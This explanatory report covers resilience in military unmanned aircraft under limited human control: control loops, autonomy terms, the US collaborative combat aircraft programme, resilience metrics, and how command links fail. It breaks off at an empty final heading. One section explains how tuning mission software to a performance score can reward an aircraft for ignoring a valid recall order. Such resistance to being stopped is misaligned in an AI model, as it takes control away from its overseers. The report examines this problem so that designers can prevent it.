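# Resilience of military unmanned aircraft operating with limited human control

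## How an unmanned aircraft is controlled and where the human comes in

A military unmanned aircraft flies without a crew on board. People on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft direct it, usually by radio. Armed forces use unmanned aircraft to watch an area, relay communications, carry supplies and strike targets. The aircraft range in size from a quadcopter that fits in a rucksack to a jet nearly as large as a fighter.

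Operators cannot always control an unmanned aircraft closely. The radio link may fail, one operator may have several aircraft to supervise, or events may move too fast for a person to respond. Resilience, for such an aircraft, is the capacity to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to disruption while preserving the function that matters. How much of that capacity must be on board depends on what the operator does during normal operation, so this section begins there.

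### One order, out and back

An unmanned aircraft system includes the aircraft, the control station, the data links and the operators. The control station can be a tablet, a shelter full of screens or a display in a fighter's cockpit. The command link is the radio or satellite connection that carries orders to the aircraft and its status back to the operator.

Suppose an operator wants a surveillance aircraft to leave one village and circle the next. She marks a point on a map and sets a height and a radius, rather than steering with a joystick or similar control. Software in the control station turns this into a short message, checks it against limits such as the edge of the permitted airspace, encrypts it and passes it to an antenna. A receiver on the aircraft decrypts the message and checks that it came from an authorised station. The flight computer then replaces the old destination,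 works out the turn and moves the control surfaces.

The aircraft acknowledges the order and, at short intervals, sends back its position, height, speed, remaining fuel and any faults. Live video takes millions of bits a second, whereas an order such as a new waypoint takes only a few dozen bytes. A link can therefore become too poor for video while still carrying orders, so the operator can still command the aircraft but no longer has a live view from its camera.

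Distance also affects control, because the radio frequencies in common use travel in nearly straight lines and the ground blocks them beyond the horizon. Over flat country the greatest range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna 2 metres up, an aircraft at 100 metres goes out of range at about 47 km and one at 6,000 metres at about 320 km. Hills or a weak transmitter shorten both distances. Beyond that range the signal needs a relay, often a satellite. A geostationary satellite sits about 35,800 km above the equator, so an order relayed through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to arrive, and the order plus its acknowledgement takes nearly half a second, not counting processing time. A pilot landing the aircraft by hand notices that delay, but an operator telling it to circle a village does not.

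If the command link stays broken for longer than a set time, the aircraft enters a state called lost link. From then on, the operator knows only its last reported position.

### Stabilising, guiding, deciding

Flying a mission involves three levels of control, and they run at very different speeds.

Stabilisation keeps the aircraft steady in the air. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how it is moving, and a computer corrects the difference between the measured and the wanted attitude, often hundreds of times a second. For roll, a simple version of the rule is

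δ = K₁(φ_wanted − φ) − K₂p

where φ is the bank angle, p the rate of roll, δ the deflection of the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft), and K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers tune. The K₁ term drives the aircraft towards the wanted bank and the K₂ term damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. A quadcopter depends entirely on a loop of this sort, because it has no natural stability and no person could adjust four motors quickly enough.

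The guidance software sets the target bank angle. It compares the aircraft's position with the route and works out the turn, climb or change of speed needed to follow it. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second with 20 degrees of bank turns with a radius of about 700 metres. If the operator wants a radius of 1,000 metres at the same speed, the software sets a bank of about 14 degrees. The software needs a good estimate of the aircraft's position, which most types get from satellite navigation.

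Mission decisions concern whether the aircraft should circle that village at all. A vehicle on a nearby road may matter more, or cloud may have made the task pointless. These decisions can take seconds or hours, and they draw on knowledge that no sensor on the aircraft can supply, such as where friendly troops are and why the commander wants the pictures.

Each level sets the target for the one below it, so a mistake at one level passes down to the next. For example, an aircraft can stay stable and accurately follow its route to a place that no longer needs to be observed.

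Almost every unmanned aircraft now in service stabilises itself. Guidance is routinely automatic too, but pilots of small strike drones often steer by hand using the camera's view, and some crews take over for landing. People still make most mission decisions.

That last boundary is moving, though less far than some descriptions suggest. In a trial covered in The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the pilot of an F-22, a crewed American fighter, sent tasks over a data link to an MQ-20, an uncrewed jet made by General Atomics. The tasks included changing waypoints and flying a patrol pattern. The company's president spoke of the software's ability to "make independent decisions". In October 2026 an F-22 pilot did much the same with a YFQ-44A, a prototype built by Anduril. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne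 Control Test*, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Both accounts rely on what the makers or the Air Force chose to release, and the October flight involved only one uncrewed aircraft. In each case the software did more than follow waypoints, choosing how to fly the task, but the pilot still chose the task.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

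Automation means carrying out steps that people fixed in advance. Autonomy is the ability to choose actions toward a set goal without an order for each one, so an operator who knows the goal may still be unable to predict the aircraft's path. "Turn for home when the battery falls to 30 percent" is automation, since anyone who knows the battery reading knows what the aircraft will do. "Photograph these six bridges before dark" calls for autonomy if the software picks the order, drops a bridge when flying into a headwind uses too much fuel, and comes back later to one that was under cloud.

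The line between the two is blurred because a route planner also follows rules that somebody wrote. A workable test is whether people set the action in advance or only the goal. Autonomy in this sense depends little on machine learning. A planner built on decades-old search methods can have a good deal of it, while a neural network that only steadies the aircraft has hardly any.

A second set of terms describes the person's role in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the aircraft does not carry out a function until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the aircraft acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the aircraft acts and nobody can step in, either because the designers intended this or because nobody is watching or connected.

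A person on the loop can veto an aircraft's action only if there is enough time. The aircraft must give warning far enough ahead for its report to arrive, for the person to notice, understand and respond, and for the order to travel back. Over a satellite link, the two journeys alone take half a second, and the person may well need several seconds more. An operator can therefore veto a turn announced ten seconds ahead, but not a swerve to avoid a collision two seconds away.

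A broken link also affects these arrangements differently. If a function needs a human in the loop, it stops because no approval can arrive. If the human was only on the loop, the function continues, but the human can no longer intervene. Neither outcome is always safe, since an aircraft that must wait for permission to turn home will run out of fuel, and one that carries on may be doing something its commander would have halted. Designers have to decide for each function what the aircraft should do when the link is lost.

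### One reconnaissance flight, function by function

It follows that asking whether an aircraft "is autonomous" rarely gets a useful answer. Take a plausible flight in which an aircraft photographs a bridge and then watches a road for three hours. One reasonable design would divide the work like this:

| Function | Who or what acts | Position of the human | If the command link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
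| Staying level in gusts | Autopilot | Out of the loop | No change |
| Following the route to the bridge | Autopilot, which the operator can redirect | On the loop | The flight continues and nobody can redirect it |
| Avoiding another aircraft seconds away | Onboard software | Out of the loop | No change |
| Following a particular vehicle with the camera | Operator | In the loop | The camera reverts to a preset pattern |
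| Leaving the road for something more urgent | Operator, after asking the commander | In the loop | Nobody can approve it, unless the commander gave leave beforehand |
| Turning home at the fuel limit | Onboard software, which the operator can overrule | On the loop | The aircraft turns home and nobody can overrule it |

Those responsible judge whether the mission has succeeded by its critical function, which is getting useful pictures of the bridge and the road to the people who need them. In this example, a broken link barely affects the flying but still damages that function. The aircraft keeps filming the road, but it cannot follow the one vehicle that mattered, and it may have to store its pictures until it lands.

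Even a single action can be divided in this way. The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, an announcement about a YFQ-44A, that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's portfolio of critical weapon systems, said that the aircraft can carry out the sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible because a human makes the decision and software performs the steps that follow. The service adds that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", but this is a statement of policy that no radio link can guarantee.

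### Small drones, remotely piloted aircraft and collaborative combat aircraft

Small battlefield drones are mostly quadcopters and light fixed-wing aircraft that one or two soldiers launch and control from nearby. Many cost so little that a unit can afford to lose large numbers of them. The operator usually gives one aircraft full attention and often steers it by hand, but the aircraft flies low, where terrain easily blocks the radio signal. Its small size and low price also limit the sensors and computers it can carry to fly without the operator.

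The American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, has a wingspan of 20 metres and can stay up for more than a day. A pilot and a sensor operator control it, often by satellite from another continent. Because of the satellite delay, a separate crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, though newer versions can do both automatically. Crews give such an aircraft plenty of attention, working in shifts if necessary, and it is too expensive to treat as expendable. Its weak point is the long chain of communication links between the crew and the aircraft.

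A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft designed to fly missions with crewed fighters and operate with substantial autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes large jet-powered aircraft that might carry out air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare or reconnaissance under the direction of human pilots. Air Force officials expect each to cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. An early planning figure of 1,000 aircraft was based on two for each of about 500 crewed fighters.

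That ratio helps explain the demand for autonomy. The pilot may be only a few kilometres from the uncrewed pair, over a short link with no satellite delay, but he cannot steer them because he is flying his own aircraft, possibly in a fight, and can spare them only a few moments at a time. Officials also told the Congressional Research Service's analysts that training could be virtual, so that the airframes would fly less and cost less to maintain. If so, many pilots will learn how the software behaves largely in simulators.

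### The American programme in late 2026

The US Air Force has moved its first collaborative combat aircraft from prototype to production, though not yet to routine service. The two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Prototypes carry the prefix "Y". The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October 2025. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule according to the Air Force. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that by September the Air Force had taken delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

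Testing continues alongside production. The Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up to work out how to use the aircraft, has flown a series of YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the exercise as a shift towards experiments led from an early stage by operators, not only test engineers. By the end of November both prototypes had fired a missile in tests. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, noted a growing focus on practical problems, including how pilots will control the aircraft from the cockpit.

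The planned numbers have grown quickly. In November 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported a plan for more than 100 aircraft in the first batch (Increment 1). With the June contracts the Air Force spoke of more than 150 by the end of the decade, and by the autumn its goal was 500 by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of about 1,000. These plans depend on budgets that Congress has not yet approved.

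The Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six suppliers, three of which (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won the first of two six-month rounds of competitive funding. All six must build to a government-owned standard so that any supplier's software can run on different aircraft. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. This arrangement should make it easier to replace software that performs badly, but two identical airframes could respond quite differently to the same broken link. The Air Force expects to choose its main software supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft.

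## What resilience means and how it can be measured

Two aircraft with identical airframes may respond differently to the same broken data link. To judge which response is better, a buyer needs a definition of resilience and a way to measure it, but engineers disagree about both.

### Prepare, absorb, recover, adapt

Much American defence research starts from a definition by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. They define resilience as the ability to "prepare and plan for, absorb, recover from, and more successfully adapt to adverse events". *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to unmanned vehicles that survey dangerous areas. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) applies the same four abilities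 to systems under cyber-attack.

A surveillance aircraft might prepare by carrying spare fuel and planning a second route. It absorbs a broken command link if it loses little of its function at first, and it recovers as that function returns. It adapts by changing something so that it copes better from then on.

Adaptation is the most loosely defined of these terms. Ligo and colleagues reproduce a matrix of what an organisation should do under each ability. Under "adapt", staff review the configuration after an incident and replace obsolete equipment. They do this work on the ground, whereas an aircraft out of contact has to adapt during the flight. The Academies' wording covers both kinds of adaptation, so a manufacturer that improves its software a month after a failed mission could fairly claim to meet it.

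The wording also does not specify what has to survive the disruption. Gaiewski and colleagues say it is the mission's critical function. In *Operational resilience* (2016), Ganin, Massaro and colleagues had already treated critical function as a quantity that varies over time, which makes it measurable. On a reconnaissance flight, that means counting useful pictures delivered rather than hours in the air.

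Robustness is narrower than resilience. Gaiewski and colleagues use the word to mean withstanding a disruption without reconfiguring anything, as an autopilot does when it holds the wings level in a gust. Robustness is not enough when a gust is too strong for the control surfaces to correct.

Kulkarni, Moon and colleagues (2024), who write about small drones in places such as mines and tunnels, divide resilience into ingredients instead of stages: robustness, redundancy (back-up systems and overlapping methods) and resourcefulness (the flexibility to deliver a function in more than one way). One navigation system they describe combines a laser scanner, ordinary and thermal cameras and motion sensors. The laser can fail in dust and the ordinary camera can fail in darkness, so the software checks which position estimates are reliable before using them. A designer can use this division almost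 as a parts list. But it ignores time, so two drones with the same parts would rate equally even if one took a second to switch sensors and the other took ten minutes.

*Drones Resilience. Capability to Cope with Unpredicted Events* (de Plinval, 2022) defines resilience as a drone's ability to keep to its flight plan despite unforeseen events that endanger it, such as a jammed actuator or a broken sensor. This definition suits a civil regulator, who approves a delivery route over a city and wants the drone to stay on it. On a military flight, however, the plan itself may be wrong. An aircraft that follows its plan accurately despite a jammed rudder counts as resilient under this definition, even if its destination no longer matters to the mission.

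### Woods's four concepts

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) sorts the existing uses of the word "resilience" into four groups.

- **Rebound** is a return to the earlier state after a shock. The command link drops for ten minutes, comes back, and the operator picks up where she left off.
- **Robustness** is the capacity to take a disturbance without losing function. Many engineers simply use "resilience" as a synonym for it.
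- **Graceful extensibility** is the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes a system beyond the limits of its design. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse just past the limit.
- **Sustained adaptability** is the capacity to go on adapting to later surprises as conditions change. For a fleet, this depends on the organisation as well as the aircraft, for instance on whether an air force can replace mission software that has stopped working well.

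The difference between graceful extensibility and robustness appears when conditions reach the limits of what designers foresaw. Suppose an aircraft finds its position by comparing the ground with stored summer photographs, but snow has fallen. A brittle navigation system keeps reporting its position with high confidence until it is badly wrong. One with some graceful extensibility detects that the match is poor, increases its estimate of the error and steers the aircraft towards a coastline that snow has not hidden. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has such limits, that these limits shift, and that those responsible usually think the system is less brittle than it is.

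Improving one of these kinds of resilience can weaken another. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* applies them to military infrastructure and gives the example of composite poles for power lines. These survive storms better than wooden poles but cost more and make a downed line harder to restore. Similarly, if a designer offsets the weight of a spare sensor by having an aircraft carry less fuel, the aircraft tolerates a failed sensor better but is less able to go somewhere unplanned.

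Woods's ideas are harder to apply to unmanned aircraft because his evidence comes largely from space shuttle mission control, hospital emergency departments and companies that run large web services, where people did the adapting. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) calls coping with surprises outside the plan "a fundamentally human capability", however much technology helps. His cases show what adaptation requires, but they don't show that onboard software can adapt when operators are out of contact.

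### A failed camera over a missing bridge

Engineers also use the terms reliability, fault tolerance and survivability for qualities close to resilience. The following example shows how they differ. An aircraft flies six hours to photograph a bridge because a commander wants to know whether lorries can cross the river. When it arrives, its main camera has failed and a flood has carried the bridge away. Traffic now uses a ford 3 km upstream.

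*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes natural failures of hardware or software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the outside world. The camera failure is natural and the missing bridge is an unexpected input, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

**Reliability** is the probability that something works as intended for a given time. If an aircraft's camera fails at random, on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it lasts a six-hour flight is e^(−6/1000), or about 99.4 percent. That figure helps a buyer choose a camera, but it is no use to an aircraft whose camera has just failed, and it does not account for events such as a flood.

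**Fault tolerance** is the capacity to keep working after a component fails. If the aircraft also carries an equally reliable infrared camera, it can switch to that when the first camera fails. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in one flight is about 1 in 28,000. This estimate no longer holds if both cameras draw power through the same connector, so engineers prefer back-ups that share as little as possible. Even perfect fault tolerance would not stop this aircraft from continuing to photograph a gap in the road.

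**Survivability**, in military aviation, usually means the capacity to avoid or withstand a hostile environment. If the aircraft climbs out of the valley because it can no longer see power lines, and lands safely at home, it has survived, even though the commander still has no answer. Radio engineers apply the word to a network's service. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) calls a network survivable if its service falls below the intended level, stays above a stated minimum and then returns to normal. A contract that requires "survivability" should specify whether the term applies to the airframe or the service.

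A **resilient** aircraft would get the commander an answer. It would have to recognise that the bridge is gone, look for where traffic now crosses, and photograph the ford with the infrared camera, probably from lower down because the image is coarser. It would need some representation of why the commander wanted the picture, enough fuel for the detour, and permission to leave its assigned area. People have to supply all of these before take-off, unless the command link still works and the operator can redirect the aircraft herself.

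Wang and colleagues point out that neither resilience nor reliability implies the other. A radio link that delivers all but one in 100,000 packets on time is reliable, while one that often loses packets but detects each loss and resends the packet is resilient.

Reliability and resilience are easier to separate in a crewed aircraft, because a person watches the conditions and works around trouble. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, Gorman and Payne (2019) argue that a machine without a crew must do this itself, across a far wider range of conditions than normal. They write about autonomous ships, but the argument also applies to unmanned aircraft. Engineers usually estimate reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures into the probability of a system failure. A standard tree treats the likelihood of a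 fault and the severity of its consequences as separable. Once the machine can detect and contain a fault, severity depends on how quickly it reacts, so Gorman and Payne want the analysis to track that reaction over time.

### The performance curve

The usual way to follow it is to plot how much of the critical function the aircraft delivers from minute to minute. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" over the common "resilience curve", because the vertical axis shows performance. If Q(t) is the function delivered at time t, Q_plan the planned level and T the length of the mission, then

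R = [(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Q(t) dt] / Q_plan

The integral gives the total delivered, dividing by T gives the average, and dividing by Q_plan compares that average with the plan. A score of 1 means the aircraft delivered all it should have, and 0 means it delivered nothing. If the planned level changes during the mission, the analyst divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the planned one, as in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026). Researchers who study cyber-attacks often get the planned curve by flying or simulating the mission without disruption, a practice that *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes.

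If two aircraft are each meant to watch a 20 km road for 180 minutes, and Q is the length of road under useful observation, the planned total for each aircraft is 20 × 180 = 3,600 kilometre-minutes.

On the interrupted flight, coverage drops to zero after an hour, stays there for 30 minutes, then climbs steadily back to 20 km over the next 12 minutes. The loss is 600 kilometre-minutes during the blackout and 120 during the climb, so the aircraft delivers 2,880 kilometre-minutes and scores 0.8. On the degraded flight, a damaged camera mount hides the same 4 km of road throughout. The aircraft covers 16 km for 180 minutes, so it also delivers 2,880 kilometre-minutes and scores 0.8.

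| | Interrupted flight | Degraded flight |
|---|---|---|
| Average divided by plan | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lowest coverage | 0 km | 16 km |
| Time below 15 km | 39 minutes | None |
| Time below 18 km | About 41 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Coverage at the end | 20 km | 16 km |

Which flight served the commander better depends on what happened on the road. The interrupted flight would have missed a convoy that drove the whole road in 20 minutes during the blackout, while the degraded flight would have seen it for most of the way. If a roadblock had stood for an hour in the hidden 4 km, only the interrupted flight would have found it, because it left no stretch of road unwatched for more than 42 minutes. The average represents both flights fairly only for a brief event that is equally likely to happen at any time and place. Either aircraft had an 80 percent chance of seeing such an event.

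In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) make the same point about deep, short dips and shallow, long ones. Their software therefore also calculates the lowest level, the time below a threshold, the speed of recovery and the level reached afterwards. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice can change which flight does better. In the table, the degraded flight does better with a requirement of 15 km, and the interrupted flight does better with one of 18 km.

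Combining the measures into a single index still requires that choice, because any index weights its components, whether or not the weights are stated. An evaluator who picks the index after seeing the results can make almost any aircraft look good. When Koenig and colleagues compared four programs for classifying gases, for example, the one that nobody retrained stayed below 80 percent accuracy throughout but scored best on an index of improvement from one disruption to the next.

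The period and the baseline matter as much. If both aircraft had flown another hour in the same condition, the interrupted flight's score would have risen to 0.85 while the degraded flight's stayed at 0.80. If scoring had stopped when coverage returned, the interrupted flight would have scored only 0.65. If the plan had required 16 km instead of 20, the degraded flight would have received a perfect score for covering the same length of road. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which uses a similar score for people whose AI assistant becomes unreliable, examines how far results depend on the baseline. It also excludes people with very low starting performance from its normalised summaries, because dividing by a very small number makes the score unstable.

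### What a good score can miss

A curve describes one aircraft meeting one disruption. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) warns that conclusions from a single curve hold only for that event and situation, and that several curves reveal more about the underlying capacity. Ligo and colleagues explain why, using cyber-attacks as an example: the same system scores worse against a stronger attack, so the area reflects the attacker's success as well as the system's resilience. They suggest plotting function against the attacker's effort instead of time. That would allow fair comparisons in a test, where the testers control the attack, but in a real operation the defenders do not know how much effort the attacker made.

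The measure also fails when the mission changes, because it can reward the wrong aircraft. In the missing bridge example, if the evaluators had defined Q as sharp pictures of the bridge site, an aircraft that circled the empty river bank would score 1, while one that left for the ford and found out whether lorries could cross there would score close to 0. Ligo and colleagues would measure whether the mission succeeded instead of how well the equipment ran, and they cite a simulation in which an attack halved a military system's performance without significantly harming the mission. For the river crossing, Q might be how much the commander knows about where lorries can cross. This is closer to what matters but much harder to score, because somebody has to judge what the commander knows.

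Woods prefers to measure a system's remaining capacity to respond to new demands, and he calls the system saturated when current demands have used up that capacity. Two aircraft could both be delivering exactly what the plan requires, one with 50 minutes of spare fuel and a working second camera, the other with five minutes and no second camera. Their performance curves would be identical, but if the ford is a 15-minute detour, only the first has enough fuel to go.

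Fuel is easy to measure, and some researchers also look for statistical signs that stability is weakening before performance drops. There is no direct measure of the software's ability to recognise an alternative its designers did not plan for. The only way to learn much about that ability is to test the aircraft in situations they did not prepare it for.

### When the aircraft is worth losing

A drone can complete its mission and still be lost, or return safely without completing it. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore separate a drone's mission goals from its own health and safety, and they want the route planner to serve both. When it cannot, the aircraft's price matters. Suppose that staying another hour to photograph a road carries a 40 percent risk of losing the aircraft. The expected loss is $800 for a $2,000 quadcopter and $8 million for a $20 million jet. A commander might readily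 accept the risk for the quadcopter but refuse it for the jet, even though the pictures would be the same.

The state of the command link can reverse the decision. Suppose the aircraft has photographed 80 percent of the road and would certainly get home if it left now, but must accept that 40 percent risk of being lost to photograph the rest. If it has been sending its pictures back live, the commander already has the 80 percent. Staying raises the expected total to 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 percent, even assuming that a lost aircraft sends nothing more. If the link is down and the pictures are stored on board, losing the aircraft loses them all. Staying then gives an expected 0.6 × 100 = 60 percent, so even an expendable aircraft should head home with the 80 percent it has. Gaiewski and colleagues assume no radio contact in their fleet-routing study, so they count only pictures that reach base,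 though they do not require every aircraft to return.

Resilience is harder to assess when aircraft depend on one another. Wang and colleagues note that a node in a network can protect itself by shifting the burden elsewhere. For example, a relay aircraft that retreats from danger may save itself but cut off three others that depended on it. An enemy that recovers a wreck may also obtain its stored data, so losing even a cheap aircraft can be serious. Those who set the critical function must specify whether it should protect the aircraft, the current mission or later operations, because software cannot infer this from the word "resilient".

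### Carrying on, or obeying a recall

Persistence causes a more serious conflict. Engineers design a resilient aircraft to continue its task despite interruptions, but a recall order is also an interruption. A commander may issue one after learning that friendly troops have entered the area or that a ceasefire has begun. If the aircraft finds a way to finish its task anyway, the persistence its designers wanted has made it more dangerous.

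The simple performance score can be higher when an aircraft ignores a valid recall. Suppose the recall arrives halfway through a three-hour flight. If the aircraft obeys, it stops delivering pictures and scores 0.5, whereas it scores 1 if it ignores the order. An engineer who tunes the mission software to raise that score is tuning it to resist recall, perhaps without noticing.

Deducting points for ignoring a stop order deters disobedience throughout the flight only if the penalty is at least 1, which wipes out the whole score. If the order comes halfway through the flight, an aircraft that ignores it still earns 0.7 after a penalty of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for obeying. A penalty of 0.6 is enough at that point, but not 18 minutes into the flight, when obeying earns 0.1 and disobeying earns 0.4. Obedience to a valid stop order therefore has to be a condition of success, so that no number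 of good pictures can make up for disobedience.

The planned performance curve also has to change when the commander recalls the aircraft. From then on, further pictures should add nothing to its score, which should instead measure how well it breaks off the task and leaves safely. An aircraft that does this promptly has performed fully and should be scored accordingly. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* allows for this change because it describes a resilient system as one that can "continue to perform as required", and after a recall the commander requires the aircraft to return.

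Woods's work supports this indirectly. He asks whether a system can keep reassessing if its plan still fits, and a recall is about the strongest evidence an aircraft can get that its plan does not fit. Woods also warns that initiative without direction leaves different units working at cross-purposes. But he is just as critical of organisations that insist on compliance with the plan, because their people stop adapting when the plan fails. The duty to obey a recall should therefore be firm but narrow, and should not grow into a rule against any action the aircraft's orders did not provide for.

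Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether a recall order is valid. If the aircraft obeys any message that looks like a recall, an enemy can end the mission by forging one. If its checks are too strict, it may reject a real order that arrives damaged or through a back-up station. Designers can reduce both errors with better authentication, but a commander still has to decide which is worse for a given mission, and the answer is different for an armed aircraft near civilians than for an unarmed one over open sea.

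A broken link is a separate problem because the aircraft cannot receive orders. It cannot tell whether the commander is silent because she has no new orders or because her attempts to recall it are failing. One remedy is to make permission to continue the mission expire unless someone renews it, but an enemy who can keep the link broken can then end the mission without forging an order. Another is to require the aircraft to return to radio range at set times, which uses fuel and reduces the time it spends observing.

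Evaluators can test whether an aircraft follows orders more directly than they can test most kinds of adaptation. They can send a recall order at difficult moments, such as just after the aircraft has changed its route or while it is using a back-up receiver, and measure how long it takes to break off after the order arrives. An aircraft that responds promptly in undisturbed flight may still fail this test, because the software that helps it recover from a fault may also restart the task it was just ordered to abandon.

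## Why human control weakens or fails during a mission

A commander can recall an aircraft only if she knows that something has changed and her order reaches the aircraft. Control can therefore fail because the command link breaks, slows down or carries false information, or because the operator is too busy to use a working link. In both cases the aircraft keeps flying without human direction, but the operator loses different things and needs different remedies.

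### How the link breaks

Interference is unwanted radio energy in the band that the link uses. An enemy may transmit it deliberately, which is called jamming, or it may come from friendly radios nearby. Its effect follows from Claude Shannon's formula for the most data a channel can carry without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the data rate in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N the strength of the signal relative to noise and interference combined. If a 2 MHz channel carries a signal seven times as strong as the noise, the limit is 6 million bits a second, enough for live video. If interference leaves the signal only a tenth as strong as the noise, the limit falls to about 275,000 bits a second. That is enough for orders and position reports but too little for good video, so a pilot who steers by the camera loses control, though an operator can still direct the aircraft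 by setting waypoints.

The two directions of the link can also fail separately. Interference near the aircraft may block incoming commands while its transmissions still reach a ground station that is free of interference. The operator then continues to receive live video but can no longer control the aircraft.

Terrain and distance cause a more predictable loss of contact. Over flat country, descending from 100 metres to 10 cuts an aircraft's radio range from about 47 km to about 19 km, and trees or ridges shorten it further. A small drone may therefore lose its link when it descends for a closer look. Doubling the distance also cuts the received power to a quarter. A planner with a terrain map can mark in advance where contact will probably fail and station a relay aircraft nearby.

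Equipment failure can cut off a single aircraft, as when its radio breaks, or every aircraft a control station directs, as when the station loses power. The operator often cannot tell a broken radio from interference or a crash, because the messages stop in each case. Contact may return if the aircraft flies clear of interference, but not if its radio is broken. Other faults, such as a failed camera, leave the link intact, so the operator can still send orders but has less information for deciding which to send.

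Commanders sometimes give up contact on purpose because an enemy can detect an aircraft by its radio emissions, as Sattler (2018) explains in *Aviation Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army monograph. Under radio silence the operator loses position reports and pictures, much as under jamming, but she knows beforehand when this will happen and can plan for it. Sattler asks how an operator can redirect such an aircraft without exposing it. A station could broadcast orders for the aircraft to receive silently, but the aircraft could not acknowledge them, so the operator would not know whether a recall had arrived. The broadcast would also reveal the station's position.

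### Slow, intermittent and false links

A partly working link can cause more confusion than one that fails completely. After a complete failure, the operator can easily see that reports have stopped, and the aircraft can switch to a behaviour that its crew set before the flight.

| State of the link | What the operator still has | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The last reported position | Nobody can redirect or recall the aircraft |
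| Slow | Reports and control, but late | She responds to a situation that has passed |
| Intermittent | Short spells of normal contact | An order goes missing or arrives twice |
| Carrying false data | What looks like a normal link | She or the aircraft acts on something untrue |

On a slow link, the age of each report matters as much as its content. If an aircraft flies at 50 metres a second and its position on the map is 30 seconds old, the aircraft may be 1.5 km from where the map shows it. An operator who does not know the report's age may direct the aircraft around an obstacle that it has already passed.

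The usual test for lost link can also miss an intermittent link, because it requires an unbroken gap of a set length. A link that works for 2 seconds in every 10 never triggers a 10-second timer, although the operator has contact only a fifth of the time. When no acknowledgement arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the aircraft missed the command or carried it out and failed to report. The operator can safely repeat "fly to this point", but repeating "climb 300 metres" may make the aircraft climb 600 unless the software detects the duplicate.

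False data is the hardest of these conditions to notice because the link appears to work normally. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* distinguishes jamming, which drowns out a signal, from spoofing, in which a sender imitates the real operator and gives false commands. Encryption and authentication make false commands harder to send, but they do not guarantee that genuine messages are accurate. For example, an aircraft with a false satellite navigation fix can report the wrong position over a secure link.

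The owner of a lost aircraft may not know which of these things happened. Sattler describes the loss of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance aircraft over Iran in 2011. Iran claimed that it had taken over the controls and landed the aircraft intact, but the circumstances remain unclear.

### Half a second by satellite

A link through a geostationary satellite delays control even when it works properly. A command and its reply travel about 143,000 km, which takes at least 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels about 120 metres in that time. The real delay is longer because the satellite is rarely directly overhead, and encryption and video compression add time.

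The operator's reaction time adds to the delay. If she needs 2 seconds to recognise an obstacle on the video and choose a turn, the aircraft will have flown 620 metres between filming the obstacle and receiving her order.

Delay can also make steering by hand unstable. If an aircraft rocks from side to side once every 0.96 seconds, a correction delayed by 0.48 seconds arrives half a cycle late. It pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, so each correction makes the rocking worse. If the aircraft rocks once every ten seconds, the same delay is about a twentieth of a cycle and does little harm. This is another reason to leave stabilisation to the onboard computer.

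Satellites a few hundred kilometres up can reduce the delay to a few hundredths of a second, but each one passes out of view within minutes, so the link has to keep switching between satellites.

### Counting drones lost to interference in Ukraine

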